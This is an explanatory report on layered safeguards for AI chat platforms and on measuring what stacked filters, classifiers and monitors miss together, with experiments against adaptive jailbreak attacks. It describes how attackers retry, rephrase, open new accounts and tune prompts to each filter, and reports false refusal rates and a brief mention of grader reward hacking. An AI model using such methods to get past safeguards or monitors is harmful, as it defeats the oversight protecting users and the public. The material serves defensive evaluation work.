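# Evaluating layered safeguards and company self-assessments of AI platform safety

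## The layers of protection on an AI platform

An AI platform is a product through which people use a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to what they type. ChatGPT (made by OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Grok (xAI) are among the most widely used. Besides the model, a platform includes filters, account rules, monitoring software and staff.

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a platform from giving harmful help. Platforms run several at once, and each one that a harmful request has to get past is a layer. Companies argue that one layer will catch what another misses. For example, Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) presents usage policies, model training, testing, real-time enforcement and the search for new kinds of misuse as parts of one layered system. Outsiders can see whether a platform answered or declined, but usually not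 which layer determined the outcome or whether another was in place as a backup. This makes it hard for them to check that the layers work together.

### One request, seven layers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to help plan a violent attack. The sequence below is based on ChatGPT and Claude, whose makers describe their safeguards publicly. Details differ from company to company.

| Layer | What it works from | What it can do | When it acts |
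|---|---|---|---|
| Account and age checks | Stated age, account history, patterns of use | Apply stricter rules, block fraudulent accounts | Before the request, then continuously |
| Trained refusal | The conversation so far | Decline, or answer without operational detail | As the model replies |
| Input filter | The prompt and any uploaded files | Warn, block, steer the reply, divert to a weaker model | Before or during the reply |
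| Output filter | The reply, sometimes read together with the prompt | Stop the reply | Before the full reply reaches the user |
| Conversation monitoring | Long chats, several chats, activity across an account | End a chat, flag an account to staff | During a chat or afterwards |
| Account suspension | Flagged chats and reviewers' judgement | Pause or close the account | After a violation |
| Reports to parents or police | Reviewers' assessment of the danger | Alert someone who can step in | After the company detects a serious risk |

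On ChatGPT, the first layer of protection applies before the user types anything. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) introduced a system that estimates whether a consumer account belongs to someone under 18. Its inputs include the hours at which the person uses the service, the age of the account and the age given at sign-up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*. Users whom the system judges to be under 18, or who give an age between 13 and 17, are automatically placed in a separate teen version, described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. The same question can therefore be treated differently depending on the account. Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's October 2026 announcement that teen accounts would no longer get practical information about weapons and security systems, even when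 the question looks harmless. These measures do little to stop adults with bad intentions, who pass the age check like any other adult.

The request then reaches the model, which is trained to refuse some requests. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the model should refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, but should still discuss violence for historical, educational or preventive reasons, without operational detail. OpenAI concedes that the difference between these two kinds of request can be subtle. When tests find harmful replies, Anthropic's safeguards staff can ask for changes to the model's training or to its system prompt, the instructions it receives before the user's text.

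An input filter is a separate piece of software, usually a classifier, that sorts text into permitted and suspect. It can read the prompt before the model responds, so it need not wait for the model to refuse. ChatGPT's automated tools check prompts, replies and uploads. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, these tools typically warn the user or block the reply when they find a match, and OpenAI bans the account only in rare cases. Anthropic builds its classifiers out of Claude models, each watching for a particular kind of violation. When one flags a possible violation, the platform can add instructions that steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it entirely. Claude Fable 5 also has what Anthropic calls a fallback, which hands the question to an older, less capable model.

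The reply needs checking too, because an innocent-looking question can draw out a dangerous answer. Early designs used one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares this with newer designs in which a single "exchange" classifier reads both. The version it recommends for real use starts with a linear probe, a very small classifier that works from the model's internal activity rather than its text. A second stage combines a probe with an exchange classifier. The input and output filters shown as two boxes on a company's diagram may therefore be one program, so counting the boxes can overstate the number of layers.

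Some requests look harmless one message at a time. The user in the example might spread the plan over a week of small questions. OpenAI therefore looks for warning signs across long conversations and between separate ones, using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files). Trained staff then read the flagged material in context and decide whether to dismiss it, act on it or pass it up for closer review. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries for each account to catch behaviour that looks like a violation only in aggregate. Under the October 2026 changes, ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times.

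If the reviewers find a serious violation, the company can close the account. OpenAI may also ban the same person's other accounts and try to detect new ones, and it hears appeals. Reports to third parties are rarer. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, and it made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026, Constantin reports. Since July 2026 it has also told parents with linked accounts when it bans their teenager over violence, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*. The company reports apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, the US centre for missing and exploited children, as OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* explains.

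### Preventing an answer and responding to one

The first four layers can keep a harmful answer from reaching the user, while the last three mostly deal with a user who may already have it. Closing an account does not take back text the user may have copied, but it can prevent the next answer, and a report can bring in someone able to prevent the act itself. Anthropic separates the two groups in its May 2025 account of the protections it calls ASL-3, written with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in mind. It lists "real-time classifier guards" under one heading and offline monitoring under another. Ending a chat automatically falls between the two groups, because it comes too late to stop the earlier replies but can prevent later ones.

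A company that counts a suspension as a successful detection should therefore also say whether the model had already answered the user. Detection also does little good unless someone responds to it well. In June 2025 OpenAI detected activity related to gun violence on a ChatGPT account and suspended it, but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the account's user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Jeong (정, 2026) describes the dispute in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, a lawyer's column on the lawsuits that followed. OpenAI says the conversations met its standard for suspension but not its higher internal standard for a police report. The plaintiffs argue that the failure to report was negligent and that the model was built in a way that reinforced the user's violent thinking. On the undisputed facts, detection and suspension both worked as designed. As of late October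 2026, nobody had proved in court that a report would have prevented the killings.

### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

Engineers call the use of several protections in a row defence in depth. No single barrier has to be perfect, because others stand behind it. The best-known image of the idea comes from the British psychologist James Reason, who studied industrial and transport accidents and set out the underlying model in 1990. Each barrier is a slice of Swiss cheese, and its holes are its weaknesses. Some holes are mistakes by the people on duty, and others come from design or management decisions made long before. A hazard that gets through one slice will normally hit the solid part of the next, but an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up.

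The International AI Safety Report uses a Swiss cheese diagram to show how several defences can compensate for the flaws in each, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*.

Layered protection depends on the safeguards missing different requests. Suppose two filters are tested on the same 100 harmful requests and each lets through 10. Together they stop all 100 if they miss entirely different requests, but the second filter adds nothing if both miss the same 10, even though each blocks 90 when tested alone. The assumption that safeguards miss different requests can fail in practice. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured seven safeguards and found that they were not independent of one another.

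The picture also tends to obscure the difference between accidents and attacks. Unlike a gas leak, a person who wants a harmful answer can search for the holes by rephrasing and trying again. Help Net Security reports that attackers who get ten attempts at prompt injection (text crafted to override a model's instructions) succeed about half the time, and that layered protections can fail when someone writes prompts aimed at each filter in turn.

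### The vocabulary of testing

The miss rate of a layer is the share of harmful requests that it fails to stop. A filter that lets through 10 of 100 harmful requests has a miss rate of 10%. The joint miss rate is the share that every layer fails to stop. For two filters that each have a miss rate of 10%, it could be anywhere from zero to 10%.

A filter that blocked everything would have a miss rate of zero, so the miss rate needs to be reported with the false refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that a platform wrongly blocks. If a platform turns away 20 of 1,000 ordinary health questions, its false refusal rate is 2%. Companies do not always publish this rate, and the figures they do publish can be mistaken for it. When Claude Fable 5 came out, Anthropic diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude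 Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that an August 2026 update cut those diversions by about 85%. This figure does not give the share of harmless questions affected. Even if every diverted question had been harmless, an 85% cut could mean a drop from 100% to 15% or from 10% to 1.5%. A diversion also differs from a refusal because the user still gets a reply, though from a less capable model.

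In a red-team test, people or programs try to make a platform do what its safeguards should prevent. A company might pay specialists to spend a week trying to get weapons advice past its filters. The result can be reported as a miss rate or in other ways. *Constitutional Classifiers++* counts serious vulnerabilities found per thousand queries, because some groups of testers sent far more queries than others. Its total includes only testers who had more than 5% of their queries refused, presumably so that people who were hardly attacking the filter don't make it look stronger than it is.

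A self-assessment is a company's own account of how safe its platform is, including tests that it ran or paid for. Anthropic, for example, publishes system cards with each new model family. An outside evaluator is a person or body, not employed by the company, that tests the platform or reviews the company's evidence. One example is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tested the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another is the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, which covertly tested four chatbots. The test, published in November 2026 as GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, set off safeguards on every platform but still obtained harmful information from each.

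### Testing the model and testing the platform

Many tests don't use the product that the public uses. Researchers often reach a model through its developer interface, or API, which lets a program send thousands of prompts and record every reply. But the company that makes the model leaves several of the layers to the developers who build on it. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* advises developers to consider requiring an account, to warn or suspend users who repeatedly break the rules, and to add their own safety filters. Developers can also choose whether to send Anthropic an identifier for each user, which would help it trace violations. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) likewise offers developers moderation tools for their own users. ChatGPT's age prediction is part of its consumer plans.

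A harmful reply obtained through the developer interface is good evidence about the model and any filters the company applies there. It does not show that the same request would have succeeded on the company's app, where another layer might have caught it. A reassuring result also does not carry over to another firm's chatbot built on the same model, because that firm may have added no filters.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides safeguards into three kinds, which helps show what a given test leaves out. System safeguards apply to people who already have access, access safeguards keep dangerous people out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. A researcher with an approved developer account has already passed the access safeguards and mostly tests the system safeguards. A single round of prompts can hardly test maintenance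 safeguards.

Testing the public product covers more of the layers, including the ones that may suspend the tester, but the tester usually sees only the final reply and has to guess which layer produced it. The platform can also change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic spent several weeks in the summer of 2026 rewriting the rules that its biology classifier applies to Claude Fable 5, so a tester who asked the same biology questions in July and September would have been testing two different versions of the platform.

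## Calculating what several layers miss together

A company that tests its layers one at a time knows each layer's miss rate, but it still needs the joint miss rate, which it can't calculate from the separate rates alone.

### Two layers

If two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂ fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the other will miss, their joint miss rate is p₁ × p₂. Two independent layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests would together miss 1%.

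The general case needs a correction. Write down a 1 whenever a layer misses a request and a 0 whenever it stops one. Both layers miss exactly when the product of their two scores is 1, so the joint miss rate is the average of that product. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far the two scores rise and fall together. The covariance, in turn, equals the correlation φ (phi) times the standard deviations of the two scores. For a score that is 1 with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). This gives:

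joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If both layers have a miss rate of 10%, the square root is 0.09. A correlation of 0.5 therefore adds 4.5 percentage points to the 1% expected under independence, for a joint miss rate of 5.5%. The second layer then stops 45% of the harmful requests that get past the first, although it stopped 90% of harmful requests when tested alone. At φ = 1, it stops none of those that get past the first. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* points out that even a correlated layer is of some use, provided it blocks something that the first lets through.

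The correlation is easy to misread when the two miss rates differ. If one layer misses 10% and the other 1%, φ cannot rise above about 0.30, even if the weaker layer also misses everything the stronger one does, so a φ of 0.3 could mean complete overlap. The formula also assumes that both layers receive the same input. Platforms often run their layers in sequence, and a layer that rewrites the prompt or adds instructions changes the next layer's input.

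### Easy and hard requests

Two filters that share no code can still miss the same requests, because some harmful requests are harder to recognise than others. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are easy to recognise and 10% are hard. Suppose also that each filter misses 1% of the easy requests and 91% of the hard ones, or 10% overall, and that the two filters fail independently on any given request.

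The two layers together miss 0.01% of the easy requests (1% of 1%) and about 83% of the hard ones (91% of 91%). Since 90% of requests are easy and 10% are hard, the joint miss rate is about 8.3%, more than eight times the 1% that the product rule gives. Of the requests that get past the first layer, 91% are hard, and the second layer will probably miss those as well. Adding more layers of the same kind lowers the miss rate only slowly. Three layers would together miss 7.5% of requests, and ten would still miss 3.9%, compared with one in ten billion if the layers were independent.

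The general rule is short. Let θ (theta) be the difficulty of a request, meaning the probability that a layer of this kind misses it. Two such layers both miss it with probability θ². Averaged over all requests, this is:

joint miss rate = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

In the example, the squared mean is 0.01 and the variance is 0.0729, which add up to 0.0829. The variance is zero if every request is equally difficult and positive otherwise. Two layers with the same pattern of difficulty therefore never do better than they would if their misses were independent, and in practice they do worse.

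### What happened with software

Engineers working on fault-tolerant software faced this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting one another, and the system uses the output most of the programs agree on. Reliability calculations for this method assumed that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of that assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

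The researchers asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before the researchers ran all 27 on the same million new tests.

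The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults appeared in programs from both universities. For example, more than one programmer, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, overlooked one of the two angles at which this happens. Knight and Leveson attributed such errors to gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the specification.

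Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing these critics of misdescribing it. A recent repeat supports the original finding. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave AI coding agents the task from the original study and obtained 48 programs that passed the entry test. In a million trials, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected. The agents came from different companies and wrote in three programming languages, yet many of the programs made the same mistake about which circle to draw around three points. Of the 158 pairs in which different agents wrote the two programs and both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

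Redundancy improved reliability on average in both experiments. In the 2026 study, a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that groups of three in the 1986 data were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups did worse than some single programs. A majority vote also fails more easily than a chain of safeguards in which any layer can block a request. The vote goes wrong when two of the three programs fail in the same way, whereas a harmful request gets through the chain only when every layer misses it.

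The difficulty rule comes from Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They imagined drawing programs at random from all those programmers might write, and defined the difficulty of an input as the share of those programs that would fail on it. They illustrated the rule with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely and both coins are tossed under the same one, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected if the tosses were independent.

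Eckhardt and Lee also warned against treating a low failure rate as a sign of independence, since how far the actual benefit of combining programs falls short of the benefit under independence depends on how much difficulty varies between inputs. In one of their hypothetical cases, a single program fails on two inputs in 10,000. A vote among five such programs makes failure about 100 times rarer, but it would be more than 100,000 times rarer if the programs failed independently. The same caution applies when a company multiplies several very small miss rates and reports an even smaller one.

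### Layers with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's model treats all versions as products of the same process, so what is hard for one is hard for the next. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed each version to come from a different method and so to have its own pattern of difficulty. The variance in the rule then becomes the covariance between the two patterns:

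joint miss rate = (mean of θ₁) × (mean of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Two layers that are each strong where the other is weak can therefore miss fewer harmful requests together than they would if their misses were independent. The table below pairs layer A from the example above with two possible partners, each of which misses 10% of harmful requests overall.

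| | Easy requests (90%) | Hard requests (10%) | All harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A misses | 1% | 91% | 10% |
| Layer B, with the same weakness, misses | 1% | 91% | 10% |
| Layer C, with a different weakness, misses | 11% | 1% | 10% |
| A and B both miss | 0.01% | 83% | 8.3% |
| A and C both miss | 0.11% | 0.91% | 0.19% |

If a company published only the right-hand figures for A, B and C, readers could not tell the two pairs apart, even though one pair lets through more than 40 times as much as the other.

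Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application, and concluded that engineers have to measure dependence. They also noted that a second component whose strengths differ from the first's can still be a worse choice than a near-copy of the first if it is much less reliable overall.

Measuring by category helps even when nobody knows the correlation. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the model to programs that detect intruders on computer networks. They pointed out that within any category of attack, two detectors together cannot miss more than the better one misses alone. For layers A and C, that limit is 1% on both easy and hard requests, so the joint miss rate is at most 1%. The overall averages would only show that it is at most 10%. This is a good reason for companies to publish miss rates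 by type of request, provided that the tests of both layers use the same types.

One reason layers on an AI platform can share weaknesses is that many of them are language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to give the same wrong answers, and more so when they are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. The main analysis used multiple-choice questions, so it provides little evidence of how much safety filters' errors overlap. But it gives some reason for concern when a company builds its filters from the same family of models they protect, as Anthropic does.

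The written policy is another possible common cause. Ron and colleagues traced some of the shared failures in their experiment to an ambiguous passage in the specification. If a policy omits a type of harm, every classifier trained on it may miss that harm, even if their designs differ. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* suggests that the model itself may also be a common cause, since all the safeguards surround it. An input that pushes the model out of its usual refusing behaviour may also disturb the safeguards that rely on that behaviour.

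### Three or more layers

With three or more layers, the correlations between pairs are not enough to determine how often all the layers miss the same request. For example, three layers might face four equally common types of harmful request. All three miss the first type, and each of the other types gets past exactly one layer, a different one each time. Each layer then misses half of all requests, and each pair misses a quarter together, as they would if the layers were independent. But all three together miss one request in four, twice the one in eight that independence predicts.

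If instead no layer misses the first type and each of the other types gets past exactly two layers, the individual and pairwise figures stay the same, but the joint miss rate is zero.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proved the general point and found a gap of this kind in practice. All 67 language models tested failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The observed figure rests on only 17 problems, but even the low end of its 95% confidence interval (3.0% to 8.1%) is above the prediction. The size of the gap need not carry over to safeguards, because the study measured wrong answers to maths problems rather than missed attacks. The mathematical point still applies, so measuring what several layers miss together requires running all of them on the same requests and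 counting how often they all miss.

### Repeated attempts

The calculations so far cover a single attempt at each harmful request, but a user can usually try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past all the layers, and the attempts are independent, a user who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

If the company closes the account after five attempts, the probability of at least one success falls to 4.9%, even though no filter has improved. The number of users who succeed still depends on how many try. Among 1,000 users who each made five attempts, about 49 would succeed.

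The benefit depends on how reliably monitoring detects failed attempts. Suppose the company has a 20% chance of noticing each failed attempt and suspending the user, instead of closing the account after exactly five. The user then gets a harmful answer before being suspended about 4.8% of the time, nearly the same as before. If the chance of noticing is only 1%, that figure rises to about 50%.

A user can undo much of this protection by opening new accounts. Twenty accounts with five attempts each provide 100 attempts, which returns the probability of success to 63%. The user needs about 20 accounts on average to succeed once, so suspension acts more as a deterrent than as a limit. Whether it deters anyone depends on how much money, time or identity checking a new account requires, and on how well the company recognises someone it has already banned.

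Attempts are rarely independent, and assuming they are can make the estimated chance of success too high or too low. A 1% success rate might mean that one request in 100 always gets through and the other 99 never do. Sending the same request 100 times would then leave the chance of success at 1%. But people who rephrase after each refusal are making new requests, and they may learn from the replies. Littlewood and Strigini add that once intruders find a hole, they may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it. If one user shares a prompt that works, the next user's chance on the first attempt may be far above 1%.

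### The cost in false refusals

Each added layer can also block harmless requests. If three layers each wrongly block 1% of them, and no two block the same one, together they block 3%. If their mistakes are independent, the total is 2.97%, and if all three block the same requests, it stays at 1%. More overlap therefore means fewer harmless requests blocked, but it also means more dangerous requests missed by every layer. Layers chosen because they work differently may miss fewer dangerous requests but block more harmless ones.

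Nearly all requests to a general chatbot are harmless, so wrongly blocking even a small percentage of them affects many people. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests would include 100 harmful ones, and the three layers could wrongly block up to about 30,000 of the harmless ones.

A company could instead block a request only when at least two of the three layers flag it. If the layers' mistakes were independent, this would cut the false refusal rate from 2.97% to about 0.03%, but more harmful requests would get through. If each layer independently missed 10% of harmful requests, the platform would let through 0.1% of them when any one layer can block, and 2.8% under the two-out-of-three rule.

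The 3% ceiling holds only if each layer behaves in the full stack as it did when tested alone. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports on an experimental stack of seven safeguards. Testing each safeguard alone implied a false refusal rate of 60% for the stack, but the actual rate was 83%.

### Fixed prompts and adapting attackers

Any miss rate is an average over a set of requests, and whoever compiles the set decides how much each kind counts. With layers A and B above, a test set in which 10% of requests are hard gives a joint miss rate of 8.3%. An attacker who discovers which requests are hard will send only those, and 83% of them will get through even though neither layer has changed. The average matches an attacker's success rate only if the attacker sends each kind of request in the same proportion as the tester, and there is no reason to expect that.

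An attacker can also write prompts that nobody included in the test. Even if the layers stop every listed prompt, some unlisted prompt might get past all of them every time. (How many tests are needed to support a claimed rate for a stable mix of requests is a separate statistical question.) *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* contains an extreme case in which one filter blocked all 100 prompts in a fixed attack but none of 100 prompts that a search program had adapted to that filter. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly argues that when AI models grade other models' answers, high accuracy on a fixed benchmark is no substitute for testing the grader on answers optimised to get high grades from it.

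Testers can't reliably calculate what the layers miss together from separate attacks on each one. An attacker may beat the first layer with one prompt and the second with another, while no single prompt beats both, so the separate results would make the platform look weaker than it is. They can also make it look stronger, for example when one layer alters a prompt in a way that helps it past the next. To find out what an adapting attacker can achieve, testers have to attack the assembled platform and adjust their prompts as they go.

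## Experiments that measure layers together

Stacking safeguards was standard advice long before anyone measured whether two safeguards around a language model miss different requests. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, August 2026) reports such a measurement for a stack of seven safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed knew of no earlier measurement for any pair.

### Three meanings of failing together

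Testers can attack each safeguard separately and compare the lists of harmful requests that succeed. Because the attacker writes a different prompt for each safeguard, this comparison only shows whether the safeguards are vulnerable to the same requests. It doesn't show whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt, which the correlation formula describes, or how often an attacker gets past all the safeguards together.

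Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three on Vicuna-7B, an older open model that refuses relatively few requests, and repeated the work on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more. They took 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and did three runs of attack programs that adapted to each safeguard. A language model graded each distinct reply five times, and they used the majority verdict. The grader declined to judge 240 of 8,003 replies. Counting those as harmless would have lowered the measured attack success rate against each safeguard by 7 to 9 percentage points, so they had a second grader judge them.

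The most useful part of the design is a control, in which the researchers ran the same attack three times on Vicuna without safeguards and compared which requests succeeded each time. The runs agreed at an average φ of 0.620. Pairs of safeguards agreed at between 0.488 and 0.646, excluding pairs that included one strong safeguard that blocked nearly everything. The highest pair exceeds the control average by only 0.026, while the three estimates behind that average differ by up to 0.094, so the agreement between safeguards is not the strong evidence of shared weaknesses that it would appear to be without the control.

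Most of the agreement between safeguards arose because some requests were much easier to get answered than others. After the researchers adjusted for how often the unprotected model answered each request, the average φ between safeguards fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. A second method, a statistical model in which difficulty is the only thing the safeguards share, predicted a φ of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value. On Llama-2 the first method produced a drop of only 34%, so the share of agreement explained by difficulty depends on the model. The safeguards were far from independent, but the researchers could not trace their overlap to any particular pairing.

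The researchers then ran all seven safeguards and the unprotected model on the same 800 attack prompts to see whether different safeguards fail on the same prompt. The last column below comes from a separate set of 100 harmless prompts.

| Safeguard | Unprotected model's own reply came back | Harmful replies | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 of 800 | 73.5% | 8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 800 | 73.5% | 8% |
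| Probe of the model's early processing | 800 | 73.5% | 15% |
| Filter for unusual strings | 793 | 72.8% | 8% |
| Probe of the model's later processing | 770 | 71.1% | 26% |
| Added safety instruction | 3 | 71.3% | 39% |
| Vote over altered copies of the prompt | 0 | 57.0% | 20% |
| Guard model (a separate model trained to spot harm) | 14 | 1.4% | 26% |

Four of the seven changed almost nothing. The text filter and the early probe have a correlation of 1.000 because neither blocked a single prompt, which could be mistaken for a complete shared blind spot. Only the row for the unprotected model shows that they blocked nothing. The researchers had set the filters and probes to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, and looser settings might have produced different results.

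### Attacking the assembled stack

Ablation means removing one layer and testing again to see what that layer contributed. The guard model was so much stronger than the rest that the researchers also attacked the stack without it:

| Configuration on Vicuna | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3.0% | 26% |
| The other six | 57.3% | 82% |
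| All seven | 2.3% | 83% |

A layer's contribution depends on which other layers are present. Without the guard model, the six weaker safeguards cut successful attacks by about 17 points. Behind the guard model, they cut successful attacks by 0.7 points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and more than tripled refusals of harmless prompts. The full stack refused 23 harmless prompts that no safeguard had refused when tested alone. Two of the safeguards change what the model writes instead of blocking it, so their effects can combine.

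Testing the six safeguards separately also made the stack look stronger than it was. Only 47.3% of the attempts succeeded against every safeguard individually, ten points fewer than succeeded against all six combined. On Llama-2, 1.3% succeeded against every safeguard individually and 6.3% succeeded against the stack. The researchers also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair let through fewer attempts than its better member did alone.

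On its own, the guard model was much better at stopping one attack program than another. The first program succeeded against it 3.0% of the time, while the second succeeded 19.3% of the time with about a thirtieth of the search budget. A company that had tested with only the first program would have had good reason to keep the guard and drop everything else, without knowing how much its protection depended on the attacker.

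### Catches that add protection

A filter can score well and still add little if the model would have refused the same requests. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) separated the requests a model refuses from those it answers. He took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and used a language model to write three versions of each, which differed in how bluntly they stated the same aim. He sent every version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, and counted a request as answered if at least one reply gave harmful help. An AI judge labelled the replies. Two human annotators checked a sample and found more harmful help than the judge had.

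Gemma answered 12 of the requests in their bluntest form and 340 in their least blunt form. Karne then tested four monitors that read the text and three that read Gemma's internal activity. He set each to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts.

Llama Guard 3, a widely used guard model, flagged 94% of the bluntest requests, or about 600, but Gemma would have refused nearly all of these anyway. Gemma answered only 12 of the bluntest requests, and the guard caught half of those. On the least blunt versions, the guard flagged 26% of the requests that Gemma refused and 4% of those it answered. All seven monitors flagged a larger share of refused requests than of answered ones on these versions, by factors of 1.1 to 6.4. Of the 344 requests that Gemma refused in the bluntest form but answered in a milder one, individual monitors missed between 153 and 321. The text monitors showed much the same weakness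 with a second model, Qwen3-32B, although the best of them caught refused and answered requests about equally often on the least blunt versions.

Combining monitors helped little. When a request counted as caught if either of two monitors flagged it, the best pair missed 108 of the 344 requests but flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts. The best single monitor missed 116 when loosened to flag the same share of ordinary prompts. With total false alarms limited to 1%, the best pair under this rule missed 163 and all seven monitors together missed 184, compared with 153 for the best single monitor. Averaging two monitors' scores beat the best single monitor for only one of the 21 pairs, which missed 133. The best single monitor's verdict changed between runs on 17% to 25% of requests, so a gap of ten misses is weak evidence of a real difference.

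Karne concludes that stacking fails because the monitors miss the same kind of request, but his figures suggest that the limit on false alarms matters at least as much. Among the 344 requests, no pair of monitors both missed more than 23 requests beyond the number expected if their misses were independent. These requests were already hard for every monitor, and each monitor in a stack had to use a stricter threshold for raising an alarm to keep the stack's total false-alarm rate at 1%.

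Retraining helped more than stacking. Karne trained one guard on harmful and harmless requests written at all three levels of bluntness. It then caught 89% of new harmful requests that Gemma answered, up from 24%, but it also raised more false alarms on harmless questions containing words such as "kill".

An operator can get part of this information without extra testing by recording whether the filter or the model produced each refusal. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, did this for one filter and found that its share of the refusals was 0%, 41% to 45%, or 99%, depending on what text it was given. The 99% came from giving the filter the plain request behind a disguised prompt, which no operator would have. The same records can show which layer causes false refusals. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a filter blocked 24 harmless prompts and the model refused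 only three more, so nearly all the false refusals came from the filter. Such counts show which layer acted, but the model might well have refused the prompts that the filter blocked first. Checking this requires a run with the filter switched off.

### Crediting the input and output layers

Karne's monitors all judge the request, whereas a layer that reads the reply has different evidence. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) measured how much such a layer adds. Their input layer combines two existing defences: spotlighting, which marks the user's text as data, and a self-reminder, which restates the model's safety obligations. In the output layer, the same model rereads its reply outside the conversation and replaces it with a refusal if it judges the text harmful. They tested the combination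 in November 2026 on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 300 harmful requests, and a single classifier graded every reply.

On fixed prompts, the combination cut successful attacks from 34.0% to 9.7% on Qwen and from 21.7% to 4.0% on Llama. The researchers also graded the replies that the output check blocked, and found that without the check the rates would have been 18.3% and 6.0%. The check stopped 26 of the 55 harmful replies that got past the input layer on Qwen, and 6 of 18 on Llama. Using two input defences instead of spotlighting alone had lowered the rate on Qwen by only about two percentage points.

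This form of ablation takes little work, but it applies only to the last layer. Removing an earlier one changes the replies, so testers have to rerun everything. Testers also learn little from this method about an attacker who adapts, because that attacker would have made different attempts without the check. With up to ten attempts per request, the attack success rate against the combination rose to 45.0% on Qwen and 11.7% on Llama. The combination was still clearly better than either input defence alone on Qwen, but on Llama its lead over the self-reminder (16.3%) could have been chance.

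Bayoumi and colleagues also argue that input defences share a weakness. On Qwen, 73% of the requests that beat spotlighting within ten attempts also beat the self-reminder. But the self-reminder failed on 60.3% of all requests, so about 60% of those that beat spotlighting would have beaten it even if the two were unrelated. The published rates imply that the two defences had different outcomes on about a third of requests. When the researchers repeated an attack on a sample of 100 requests, about a quarter of the outcomes changed. As in the August study, outcomes matched no more often between two defences than between two runs of the same attack.

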